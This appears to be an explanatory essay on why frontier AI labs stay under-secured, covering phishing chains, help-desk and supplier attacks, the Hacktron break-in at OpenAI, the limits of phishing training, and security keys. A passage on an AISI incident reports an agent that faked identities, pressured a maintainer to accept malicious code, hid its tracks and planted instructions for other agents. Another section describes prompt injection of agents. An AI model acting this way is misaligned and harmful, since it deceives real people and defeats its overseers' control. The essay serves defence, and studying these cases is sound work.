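# Social engineering and deployment cost as limits on securing frontier AI labs

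## What AI developers protect, and from whom

Frontier AI developers, often called labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Criminals, rival companies and foreign intelligence services have reason to steal their trained models, the know-how behind them, and access to systems that the public cannot use. Much of protecting these assets is ordinary computer security, and many of the techniques are well understood. Developers still protect their assets less well than those techniques would allow, and two of the main reasons are social engineering and deployment cost.

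Social engineering means getting access or information by deceiving, pressuring or befriending a person. Phishing is social engineering by message or call, usually to obtain a login or get software installed. Some phishers instead try to steal a session token, the data that keeps a user logged in, because it may let them in without a password. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), Ladish and Heim called human operators generally the weakest part of a computing system. Their examples were a developer who falls for a phishing message, an attacker who takes over the phone number that receives login codes, and a caller who persuades a help-desk employee to reset a key account's password. An insider, someone who misuses legitimate access, doesn't need such tricks. Insiders may act alone, or an outsider may have planted, recruited or coerced them.

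Deployment cost is the money, staff time, delay and slower research that come with putting a security measure into use. Competition makes this cost harder to bear. Sella Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that a US company that invests heavily in security is at a disadvantage if the other market leaders do not follow.

Social engineering limits security because it exploits access that staff need to do their jobs, so better software can reduce the danger but not remove it. Deployment cost limits security because every protective measure hinders the research to some degree, and a developer unwilling to accept that will leave a known defence unused.

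### What a thief gains

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. Their value comes from the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of using it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). These figures understate the gap even for 2024, because they leave out talent and infrastructure, as Nevo, the report's lead author, pointed out in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). A thief still needs computing power to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the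 weights fill in, but Nevo considered both small obstacles compared with producing the weights from scratch.

Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. A company can monitor customers who use a model through its servers, but not a copy running elsewhere, and further training can remove the refusals it trained into the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the thief would also escape the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that push companies towards safe deployment.

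Nevo argued that whether a stolen model loses its value when better ones appear months later depends on what the thief wants it for. In a race between countries or companies, the advantage fades, but the thief may still end up years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, also puts the possible loss at years of technological lead. If a model can help someone do serious harm, it remains just as useful for that purpose after a stronger model is released elsewhere.

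The size of model weights helps the defender. Frontier models take up terabytes, according to RAND, so copying their weights takes time and produces traffic that a company can watch for. Egress limits exploit this by capping how much data can leave a protected network in a given time.

Algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how for building better models, can't be protected this way. They are held in code, documents and people's heads. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) noted that such a secret can be just a couple of lines of code, and that it can both speed up a rival's research and help an adversary plan sabotage. A thief who takes insights, rather than the weights of one model, may be able to build the next model if it also has the chips and data. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) stresses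 that this knowledge leaks through conversation as well as through computers. The main protection is therefore the compartment, a project or place open only to named people who need it for their work.

Internal access is the ability to use a company's unreleased or restricted systems without taking a copy of them. The models inside a lab can be more dangerous than those it sells. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists versions without safety guardrails, versions deliberately trained to misbehave, and models with access to the company's own training infrastructure. The essay also describes a reported case from April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. A company can cut off such an intruder, but it cannot cut off someone who has stolen a copy. Until it does, the intruder can use the model and may be able to use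 its answers to build an imitation.

### Attack vectors, attackers and security levels

RAND built its framework from published evidence and interviews with 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at frontier developers. The framework lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories. These vectors divide roughly into those that depend on a person's cooperation or mistake and those that don't, though RAND did not sort them this way.

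| Category | Vectors | Does it work through people? |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Sometimes: phishing can deliver the code |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Partly: social engineering is one of the four |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Mainly technical |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Partly: staff misconfigure systems or leave stray copies |
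| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Mainly technical |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps | 3 | Mainly technical |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Partly: staff may plug in a device that an attacker has left |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Partly: vendors with access to information are one of the three |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Entirely: bribery, extortion and the placing of job candidates, among others |

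Six of the 38 vectors target people by definition: social engineering and the five under human intelligence. This count understates their importance, because an insider can help with attacks in many of the categories, and the experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. RAND also warned that strength in one category does not make up for a gap in another. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights if it has no defence against bribery.

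RAND grouped attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, on a single scale that combines their money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. The experts then rated from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation by each class was to succeed with each attack vector against an average technology company with only basic protection. RAND placed each countermeasure at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the relevant vector, then adjusted these placements in further rounds with the experts. By these ratings, eight vectors were realistic only for the top two classes.

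These scores combine expert opinions and are not measured success rates. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks and weaker attackers, but disagreed widely about human intelligence and what the strongest states can do. The framework is therefore a better guide to which attacks through people are possible than to how often they happen.

The security levels, SL1 to SL5, follow from the classes. Each names the attacker that a system at that level should stop.

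| Level | Attacker class | Whom it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | OC2 | Professional hackers in most opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks |
| SL3 | OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist groups and insiders |
| SL4 | OC4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in most of their standard operations |
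| SL5 | OC5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations |

RAND describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it asked only that one could plausibly claim this. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at that level as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

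Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. At SL2, RAND called for hardware security keys for sensitive actions. These provide phishing-resistant authentication, in which a cryptographic key works only with the genuine site, so a fake site captures nothing usable. SL3 adds an insider threat programme and requires more than one person to approve sensitive access to the weights. The simplest such rule is two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. SL4 adds egress limits built into hardware, and SL5 adds an air gap, which separates a network from all outside networks. Cost and effort rise steeply with each level. Among the SL4 and SL5 measures, the experts argued most over those that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture.

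For attacks through people, the important step is from SL2 to SL3. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. SL3 groups insiders with criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

### Where developers stand

Developers do not publish a security level, so outsiders have to estimate it. In 2024 RAND listed eight urgent measures, including setting up insider threat programmes and cutting the number of people with access to the weights. It judged that frontier developers had not yet fully implemented them, and that most were feasible within about a year if a company prioritised them.

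Thiergart gave a more specific estimate on 30 May 2025. She thought most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with perhaps a few very advanced ones starting on SL4 and some still at a much lower level. She co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group that works with the labs, so she knew more about their security than most outsiders, but she presented this as her own estimate and said that nobody had stated it publicly. If she was right, the typical lab in mid-2025 had only begun to build the defences that RAND considers necessary against a lab's own staff.

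*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives a newer estimate, rating the security of frontier developers in 2026 as broadly equivalent to SL3, but cites no source for the rating. The essay does cite some evidence of movement beyond that level. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it lets only pre-approved programs run in parts of its systems, which is an SL4 measure. It also reported that it limits outgoing bandwidth, though in the network and not in hardware as SL4 requires. Together, the two estimates suggest progress of up to one level in a year, but they were made by different people using their own judgement, which may explain part of the difference.

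The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, is more cautious and assigns no security level. It says that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, while others have made no public security commitments. By every account, developers cannot yet meet SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* places current best practice below it, and RAND estimated in 2024 that developing the missing measures might take about five years.

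According to the same international report, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. RAND, citing press coverage of models from Meta and Mistral, counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had irreversibly leaked. The two statements are consistent if a leak does not count as a theft. Neither is very reassuring about states, since most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them, and national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

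### Why the number of people matters

One of the most disputed questions in RAND's interviews was how many people should have authorised access to the weights. Some experts insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

Suppose that *n* people have access, and that each has the same chance *q* of failing within some period. Failing can mean falling for a deception or deciding to sell the weights. Each person then holds firm with probability 1 − *q*. If one person's conduct has no bearing on another's, the probability that all of them hold firm is 1 − *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *q*)^*n*. The chance that at least one fails is whatever remains:

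P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If each person's chance of failing, *q*, is 1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 18% with 20 people, 39% with 50, and over 99.99% with 1,000. Training that halves *q* would still leave the group of 1,000 with a chance above 99%. To bring that down to 5%, a company would have to reduce each person's chance of failing to about 1 in 19,500, which is far harder than shrinking the group.

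Nevo used the same reasoning in his interview. He doubted that any chief executive has 50 employees they can trust with 98% confidence not to steal the weights, but supposed that one did. If all 50 could read the weights in full, the chance of no leak would be 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36% (he said about 37%), leaving about a 64% chance of a leak. The 2% risk per employee is his illustration, not an observed rate.

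The formula assumes independence, but real failures often share a cause. If half of all phishing messages fool nobody and the other half have a 2% chance of fooling each recipient, the average is still 1%, but the chance that a given message fools at least one of 50 people drops from about 39% to about 32%. In the extreme case, where everyone fails together or nobody does, it is 1%. So when people share the same weakness, the formula overstates the chance of at least one failure and misses that failures will come in clusters. This matters for a rule like two-party authorisation, which gives no protection if one message fools both approvers.

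Differences between employees raise the figure. If 49 employees each have a 0.5% chance of failing and one has a 25.5% chance, the average is again 1%, but the chance of at least one failure rises to about 42%. An attacker who can identify the most vulnerable employee needs to approach only that person. Repetition also raises the risk, because *q* refers to a single attempt or period and an attacker can try again later.

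The damage from one failure depends on what the compromised account can reach. In Nevo's example, one failure is enough for a theft because all 50 people can read the weights. An ordinary employee who gives away a password lets the attacker in, but not necessarily as far as the weights.

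## How deceiving one employee or supplier opens a company's systems

An attacker needs more than a login or a foothold on an employee's laptop to steal data, so security teams think of an intrusion as a chain of steps. The attacker researches a target, contacts them under a believable pretext, captures a login or session token, widens the access and takes data out. Every step must work, so the chance of a theft is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones succeeded.

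As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of the people an attacker approaches give up a usable login, that one in ten of those logins leads to something valuable, and that half of the thefts finish before anyone intervenes. Each approach then has a 1 in 400 chance of success. If the attacker makes 200 independent approaches, the chance of at least one successful theft is about 39%.

The later steps are unlikely to be independent, though, because an attacker faces the same internal systems with every captured login. If a company has separated those systems well, 20 captured logins may all fail to open anything valuable, but if it hasn't, most of them may succeed. A company can halve its risk from a single attempt at deception by halving either the share of staff who fall for it or the share of accounts that open anything valuable.

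### The chain, step by step

The attacker first has to know whom to approach and what that person would expect to receive. Much of this is public, because researchers sign papers, publish code and speak at conferences, and professional networking sites list who works where. A company can't hide who its staff are, but it can say less about its internal tools and reporting lines.

The approach depends on a request that fits the target's ordinary work. The security company Proofpoint described an example in 2024, which Axios covered in *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack*. A Chinese-speaking hacking group sent phishing emails to fewer than ten people, all tied to one leading US AI organisation that Proofpoint did not name. The sender used a free email account, posed as a user having trouble with an AI tool, and claimed that the details were in an attached zip file. The file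 contained a trojan, a malicious program disguised as something harmless. Staff at an AI company have good reason to read such a complaint, and customers often write from free email accounts.

The malware was nearly identical to files that Cisco had found the previous November in a scheme against people in Central and East Asia. The group apparently reused its software and put the new effort into choosing recipients and writing to them. Axios called such a precise and limited campaign rare. A narrow campaign is also harder to catch, since fewer people receive the message and might report it. The coverage does not mention anyone opening the file, so the case is evidence that attackers were singling out AI staff by 2024, but not that they succeeded.

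Next, the target has to type a password, approve a login request or run a file, and what the attacker gains depends on which. A password alone is of little use if the company also asks for a second proof of identity. A session token can be more useful, because the site issued it after the employee had passed every check. But the token stops working once it expires or the company revokes it, so the attacker has limited time. Malware on the employee's laptop can get round this limit by copying new tokens as they appear, which security keys do not prevent.

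How far the attacker can go from there depends mostly on decisions the company made long before the attack. Many companies use single sign-on, which lets one login open email, documents, chat and code, so an intruder with an employee's login can reach whatever that employee could. They can also search messages and files for other passwords. With what they learn there, they can try to deceive colleagues by writing from the employee's real account, which is more convincing than any message from outside.

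Finally, the attacker has to get the data out before anyone reacts, which is much harder with a model's weights than with an algorithmic insight that may fit in a screenshot.

### Help desks, connected apps and suppliers

An attacker can often get into an employee's account without contacting the employee, by deceiving someone who controls access to it. Help desks restore access for people who have lost a password, phone or security key, so a caller who convinces the help desk that they are a locked-out employee gets a new login.

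This route depends on how the help desk checks identity. If it asks for a birth date, a staff number or a manager's name, the attacker may already know the answers from earlier research. Calling the employee back on a number already on file is a better check, but it fails if the attacker has taken over that number, which was one of Ladish and Heim's examples. A strong login does not help, because a reset replaces it with new, valid credentials. Account recovery therefore has to be as strict as ordinary login.

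Attackers can also get in through connected applications. Many office services let a user give an outside application permission to read their email, files or code. Once the user approves, the service issues a token that the application can use from then on, often under a standard called OAuth. An attacker might persuade an employee to approve a harmful application, or steal the token from a legitimate one, which requires no deception. Either way, the attacker does not need the password, and changing it may not end the access. The damage depends on how much the permission covers and on whether the company restricts which applications its staff can connect.

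AI coding tools make this route more important, because they need broad access to code to be useful. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Allowed GitHub Token Compromise* reports that researchers found a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, that attackers could have exploited to obtain tokens for GitHub, where many companies store their source code. Attackers would not have had to deceive anyone, but the tokens were valuable only because users had connected Codex to GitHub.

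Suppliers and contractors are a third way in. An AI company can set security terms in a contract, but it does not train the supplier's staff or run the supplier's login system. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used to track activity on the website for its API, which developers use to build products on OpenAI's models.

The break-in appears to have begun with phishing by text message (smishing). Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* (2025) reports that the company detected a smishing campaign on 8 November and then worked to remove unauthorised access. It does not explain who received the texts or how they led to the access. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that the hackers used a text message to compromise some of Mixpanel's internal systems. eWEEK's *OpenAI Confirms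 Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* adds that the texts were designed to trick employees, which fits Mixpanel's decision to reset all its staff's passwords. It is unclear whether somebody gave up a password, a login code or a session token, and Mixpanel both replaced credentials and revoked active sessions.

The attacker exported a dataset about some of OpenAI's customers. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), it may have included:

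- names and email addresses;
- approximate location, browser and operating system;
- the websites that had referred users to OpenAI's platform; and
- the identifiers of users' accounts and organisations.

The breach did not expose conversations, API requests, passwords, API keys, payment details or session tokens, and the attacker did not enter OpenAI's own systems. In December the company said the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help tickets or logged in to the API website.

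The direct damage was therefore small, but OpenAI warned customers that the stolen data could be used for phishing and social engineering. A fake message from OpenAI is easier to believe if it quotes the recipient's real account identifier. The attacker also benefited from a delay of more than two weeks. Mixpanel learned of the export on 9 November, but OpenAI could not see exactly whose details had been taken until Mixpanel gave it a copy of the dataset on 25 November. OpenAI disclosed the breach the next day, stopped using Mixpanel, and began wider security reviews of its other suppliers.

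Mixpanel held customer records but nothing that would help someone build a model. Other outside parties have access to more, such as the contractor whose account reportedly let intruders reach Mythos Preview. To estimate the damage a deceived supplier could do, a company has to look at what each supplier can reach.

### The break-in at OpenAI that deceived nobody

Attackers can also enter the chain partway by exploiting a software flaw instead of deceiving someone. In September 2026 the security company Hacktron described how its researchers had done this to OpenAI that July. News reports emphasised that the researchers had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and had reached OpenAI's internal code less than 72 hours after their first discovery. Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) attributes the break-in to two flaws and describes no step in which anyone was tricked. Bradbury's *Researchers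 used Claude to hack OpenAI* (2026) explains the same sequence in plainer terms.

| What the researchers reached | How they reached it | What employees had done |
|---|---|---|
| The server behind OpenAI's public help forum | A flaw in libheif, an image-processing library; a specially made image was enough to take control | Nothing |
| Forum users' login tokens | Control of the server | Logged in to the forum as usual |
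| ChatGPT and Codex accounts | A flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on, which let forum tokens work on those services | Used the same account for both |
| OpenAI's internal code repository | A link between an employee's Codex account and OpenAI's GitHub organisation | Connected the tool for their work |

The researchers then had the employee's Codex propose a harmless change to the internal code to prove they had got in. None of the OpenAI staff whose accounts were involved had opened a suspicious message or given anything away, though the case is often described as a hack of staff. Awareness training would not have helped them, and neither would a stronger login, since they had already logged in when the researchers took their tokens.

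The case is still relevant to social engineering because an attacker who had stolen that employee's session token through phishing could have used the same link from Codex to GitHub. Hacktron's timeline puts control of the forum server between 05:00 and 06:00 UTC and access to an employee's account between 13:30 and 15:30, so the move from a public forum to internal code took less than half a day.

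It is less certain what a thief could have taken. Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI* cites people familiar with OpenAI's systems as saying that the repository holds the company's algorithmic secrets but is not thought to contain model weights. The researchers avoided sensitive material and stopped once they realised what they could reach. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of information about private repositories and code changes. The researchers had reported the problem to OpenAI before they entered the employee's account, so the episode doesn't show how quickly OpenAI would have noticed an intruder who gave no warning.

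OpenAI fixed its side about 14 hours after the first report and paid a reward of $6,500. According to a spokesperson quoted in CNA's *Researchers used Claude to breach OpenAI's internal systems*, the company had narrowed what the forum's login tokens could do and revoked the affected ones. These changes limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, however the thief got it.

Claude's part in the break-in was technical. The researchers first used a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic offers to qualified security practitioners. It helped them find the image flaw but could not produce an attack that worked reliably. Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5, which produced a working attack in about three hours, according to CNA. Many other companies, including Slack and Meta, also use the flawed library in their software. AI had made it much quicker to enter the chain without deceiving anyone,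 and defenders should expect the same attacker to try both technical attacks and deception.

### What AI changes about deception

Careful deception used to take a lot of labour, because somebody had to read about each target, think of a plausible reason to write, and answer any reply. Attackers therefore tailored their messages to a few valuable people and sent everyone else crude mass messages. A language model can do the reading and writing for each target cheaply.

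In 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested how well AI can carry out spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, they sent phishing emails to 101 participants in four groups. Of those who received generic phishing messages, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for messages written by human experts, and also 54% for messages from an AI system that researched its targets and wrote to them without help. When a person corrected the system's work, 56% clicked. The information the system collected about its targets was accurate and useful in 88% of cases.

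If the researchers split the participants about evenly, each group had only about 25 members, so the true rate behind a result of 54% could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 74%. The experiment gives good evidence that tailored messages beat generic ones and that AI could produce them, but it can't show that the AI matched human experts exactly. A click is also only part of one step in the chain, since the target may still decline to enter a password.

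In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), Heiding and Lermen tested AI-written phishing messages on 108 older volunteers, and 11% fell for them. Because the participants and messages differed from those in the 2024 experiment, the lower rate doesn't mean that AI phishing had become less effective. Neither experiment measured how staff at an AI company would respond, and the models involved are now well behind the best. The 2024 result is best read as showing what cheap automation could already do at the time.

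In both experiments, people decided to send the deceptive messages. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, disclosed an incident in which an AI agent used deception without being instructed to. An agent is an AI model that works through a task over many steps with access to tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test of seven models on two simulated networks, where each agent had to solve a security challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

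In 10 of AISI's 122 runs of the challenge, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 rate is a poor guide to how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent under unusual conditions.

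The most serious effort closely followed the early steps of the chain. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project, where a human maintainer has to approve changes. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. It also sent messages and files directly to people to get them or their AI coding tools to run harmful code.

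The maintainer refused to approve the change. A member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage. AISI found no real-world harm, but judged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would otherwise have prevented it.

It is only partly clear why the agent behaved this way. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. But it also broke the rules in some runs where it had everything it needed. Nobody had instructed it either to deceive people or to avoid doing so. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or to what extent it thought the exercise was fictional. In *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new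 security incident*, Liu and Gold report that Anthropic stressed that AISI had removed the safeguards and set no specific restrictions on using the internet. They also quote AISI as saying that it had never before seen unprompted deception of this severity aimed at a real person.

One refusal is weak evidence of how often such attempts would succeed against other people. The method is still worrying, because a reviewer who sees several accounts support a change may take them for independent opinions, and an agent can create any number of accounts. Open-source maintainers are suppliers of a sort, since AI companies use a great deal of software maintained by volunteers. A maintainer who gives in to pressure could let harmful code into companies that have never heard of them. The libheif flaw was an accident, but it showed how far the effects of a single library can spread.

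The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no real-time monitoring designed for the evaluation, and has since begun adding it.

### When the deceived party is an AI agent

Attackers can also deceive AI agents. A company that gives an agent an employee's permissions, so that it can read email, search documents or change code, creates another way into that employee's account. The agent receives its instructions as text, just as it does web pages, messages and files, so attackers hide instructions in something it will read, a technique called prompt injection. If the agent follows them, it acts for the attacker with the employee's permissions, without the attacker needing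 a password or session token.

For the attack to work, the agent still has to read the attacker's text and treat it as an instruction, its permissions have to cover what the attacker wants, and the attacker needs a way to get the results out. Companies have the most control over the permissions. An attacker can do much less with an agent that can read only one project and can't send data outside it than with one that can do everything its user can.

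The AISI incident included attempts of this kind, in which the agent planted hidden instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might pick them up and carry them out. One agent also left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with directions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these. A stranger's text on a public website changed what they did, although they were not exactly deceived, since they were working on the same task and had a reason to accept the offer.

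Hacktron's break-in exploited a simpler weakness. Once the researchers controlled an employee's account, they had that employee's Codex propose a change to OpenAI's internal code. They did not need prompt injection, because their instructions came through the account that Codex was supposed to obey. A colleague might have wondered why the employee was suddenly proposing a change that advertised an outside security company. A company has to build that kind of scrutiny into its agents' work, for example by requiring a person to approve sensitive actions. OpenAI never accepted the proposed change, but the researchers could already read files in the repository.

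## Which defences against phishing work

Some defences against phishing, such as training, depend on an employee noticing that a message is deceptive. Others, such as security keys, still work when the employee believes the message and does what it asks. Companies usually use both kinds, but in large trials, training has barely changed how often people click on phishing links. A security key makes a stolen password almost useless on its own.

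### What training achieves

Many organisations train staff with a yearly security course and simulated phishing emails. An employee who clicks the link in a simulated email sees a page that explains the mistake, a method the industry calls embedded training.

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested both methods at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Over eight months of 2023, the centre sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails in all. It randomly assigned the employees to five groups of just under 4,000. Employees failed a test if they clicked the link in the email. Four of the groups then saw different versions of a training page, while the control group saw only an error message.

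The trained groups failed less often than the control group, but by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The researchers also report this difference in relative terms, as a 9.5% lower likelihood of failing, which sounds larger but is the same effect.

The yearly course made no visible difference. Employees who had finished it within the past month clicked on phishing links about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it. This is weaker evidence because every employee had to take the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. A course with a permanent benefit would produce the same pattern, although earlier research suggests that such knowledge fades within months.

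The wording of the email mattered far more than training. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. An attacker could therefore gain 29 percentage points by changing the message, about 17 times the reduction from training. Most employees eventually clicked, with the share who had done so at least once rising from under 10% in the first month to 56% by the end of the study.

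A gain of 1.7 points matters even less when an attacker needs only one person to fail. Suppose 100 employees receive a message that has an independent 10% chance of fooling each of them. The chance that it fools at least one is 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%. If training lowers the failure rate to 8.3%, the chance is 1 − 0.917^100, or 99.98%. The company can expect about eight compromised employees instead of ten, which saves some work afterwards but barely changes the attacker's chance of getting in.

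Training does slightly better against a campaign with few recipients. With ten recipients, the same improvement lowers the chance that at least one falls for the phishing email from 65% to 58%, which is still poor protection against an attacker who can try again.

### Why it achieves so little

One reason is that few people read the training page. Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the visits ended within ten seconds, and employees formally completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail a later test than those who received one but didn't complete it. But employees chose whether to finish, so those who did may already have been more careful.

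Training can also backfire. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran a 15-month experiment with 14,773 employees of a large company. Half were shown a training page if they fell for a simulated phishing email. That half clicked 3,593 times, against 3,087 for the other half, and took 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password. False confidence is one possible explanation, since 43% of the survey respondents who remembered the page said it made them feel safe. The training was voluntary, so the experiment doesn't show what compulsory training would do.

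The content of the training page may explain some of the disagreement between these trials. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analysed 17 simulated campaigns at a large university between 2016 and 2020. Of the employees who clicked on one simulated email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not clicked. Much of this gap reflects lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

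This effect largely disappeared when the page urged staff to report suspicious messages, or when it focused on the emotions and mental shortcuts that phishing exploits. Pages that marked up the warning signs in the email slightly increased repeat clicking. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the analysis can't show whether any page was better than no training.

### The case for teaching people to report

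Teaching staff to report phishing has a better rationale than teaching them never to fall for it. An attack can succeed if just one recipient makes a mistake, but one report may be enough for the security team to delete the other copies of the message, block the fake site and reset any passwords that staff have entered.

Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports on simulated emails arrived within five minutes, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. The researchers would expect a campaign that reached 100 employees to produce 8 to 25 reports, very probably including one in the first five minutes. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15-month study, and those who received positive feedback reported more.

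The extra work of handling reports was manageable. About 68% of the reports were accurate, and an automated filter dealt with most of the rest. More than 21,000 people used the button, but IT staff had to examine only about 1.5 emails a day by hand. In the last five months, the reports also revealed 252 real, large phishing campaigns.

Reporting works less well against phishing campaigns that target only a few people, which an AI developer has to expect. Frequent computer users in Lain and colleagues' experiment reported 22% of the simulated emails they received, while the overall rate at Hydari and colleagues' university was 5.6%. If eight people receive a message and act independently, the chance that at least one reports it is about 86% at the higher rate and 37% at the lower one. Staff at an AI company may be closer to the higher rate, although Lain and colleagues were unsure whether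 their results apply to companies made up of IT specialists.

It is also unclear how much training improves reporting. Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking on a simulated phishing email and then seeing a training page raised an employee's chance of reporting the next one by only about 0.8 percentage points. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting speed. A company could reasonably keep a short course that shows people where the reporting button is, but it has little evidence that training will do more than that.

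Automatic warnings also help employees judge a message. In Lain and colleagues' experiment, a short banner saying that an email looked suspicious clearly reduced clicks, and a longer banner that listed the reasons did no better. But the company put these banners only on its simulated phishing emails, so some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. The effect could be weaker if banners also appeared on legitimate messages.

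### How a security key defeats a fake login page

Most modern security keys follow a standard called FIDO2. WebAuthn is the part of it that lets websites and browsers communicate with the key. A login works as follows:

1. When an employee registers a security key with a site, the device creates two mathematically linked numbers. The private key stays inside the device, and the site stores the public key. The device ties the pair to the site's address.
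2. At each later login, the site sends the browser a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser adds the address of the page that the employee is actually visiting.
4. If the device holds a pair for that address, the employee touches it, and it uses the private key to sign the challenge and the address.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

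Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check one. A thief who copies the site's list of public keys therefore can't use it to log in. An old signature doesn't help either, because each login has a different challenge.

The address is what defeats phishing. In a relay attack, the attacker sets up a fake login page and passes whatever the employee types to the genuine site within seconds. This works against the six-digit codes that many companies use as a second proof of identity. An app on the employee's phone computes each code from the current time and a secret that it shares with the site:

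code = f(secret, time)

Nothing in this formula depends on where the employee types the code. If the attacker enters it on the genuine page before it expires, the site accepts it. The security key's response has a different form:

response = sign(private key; challenge, address)

The attacker can start a login at the genuine site, obtain a real challenge and forward it to the fake page. But the browser sends the security key a request tied to the fake page's address, and the security key holds no key pair for that address, so it doesn't respond. Even if it did sign, the signature would cover the fake page's address and the genuine site would reject it. The attacker can't change the address without invalidating the signature.

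With WebAuthn, the browser checks the site's address every time, whereas training relies on employees to compare addresses by eye. Password managers offer weaker protection of the same kind by filling in a password only on the correct site. Ho and colleagues suggest that either tool may be a better investment than training. However, an employee who thinks the password manager is broken can still copy the password across by hand, which isn't possible with a security key.

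Security keys don't protect against phishing if the site also accepts a weaker login. An attacker can use a fake page to tell the user that the key isn't working and ask for a text-message code instead. A company therefore has to require keys for every application that matters, rather than make them optional.

### The attack on Cloudflare

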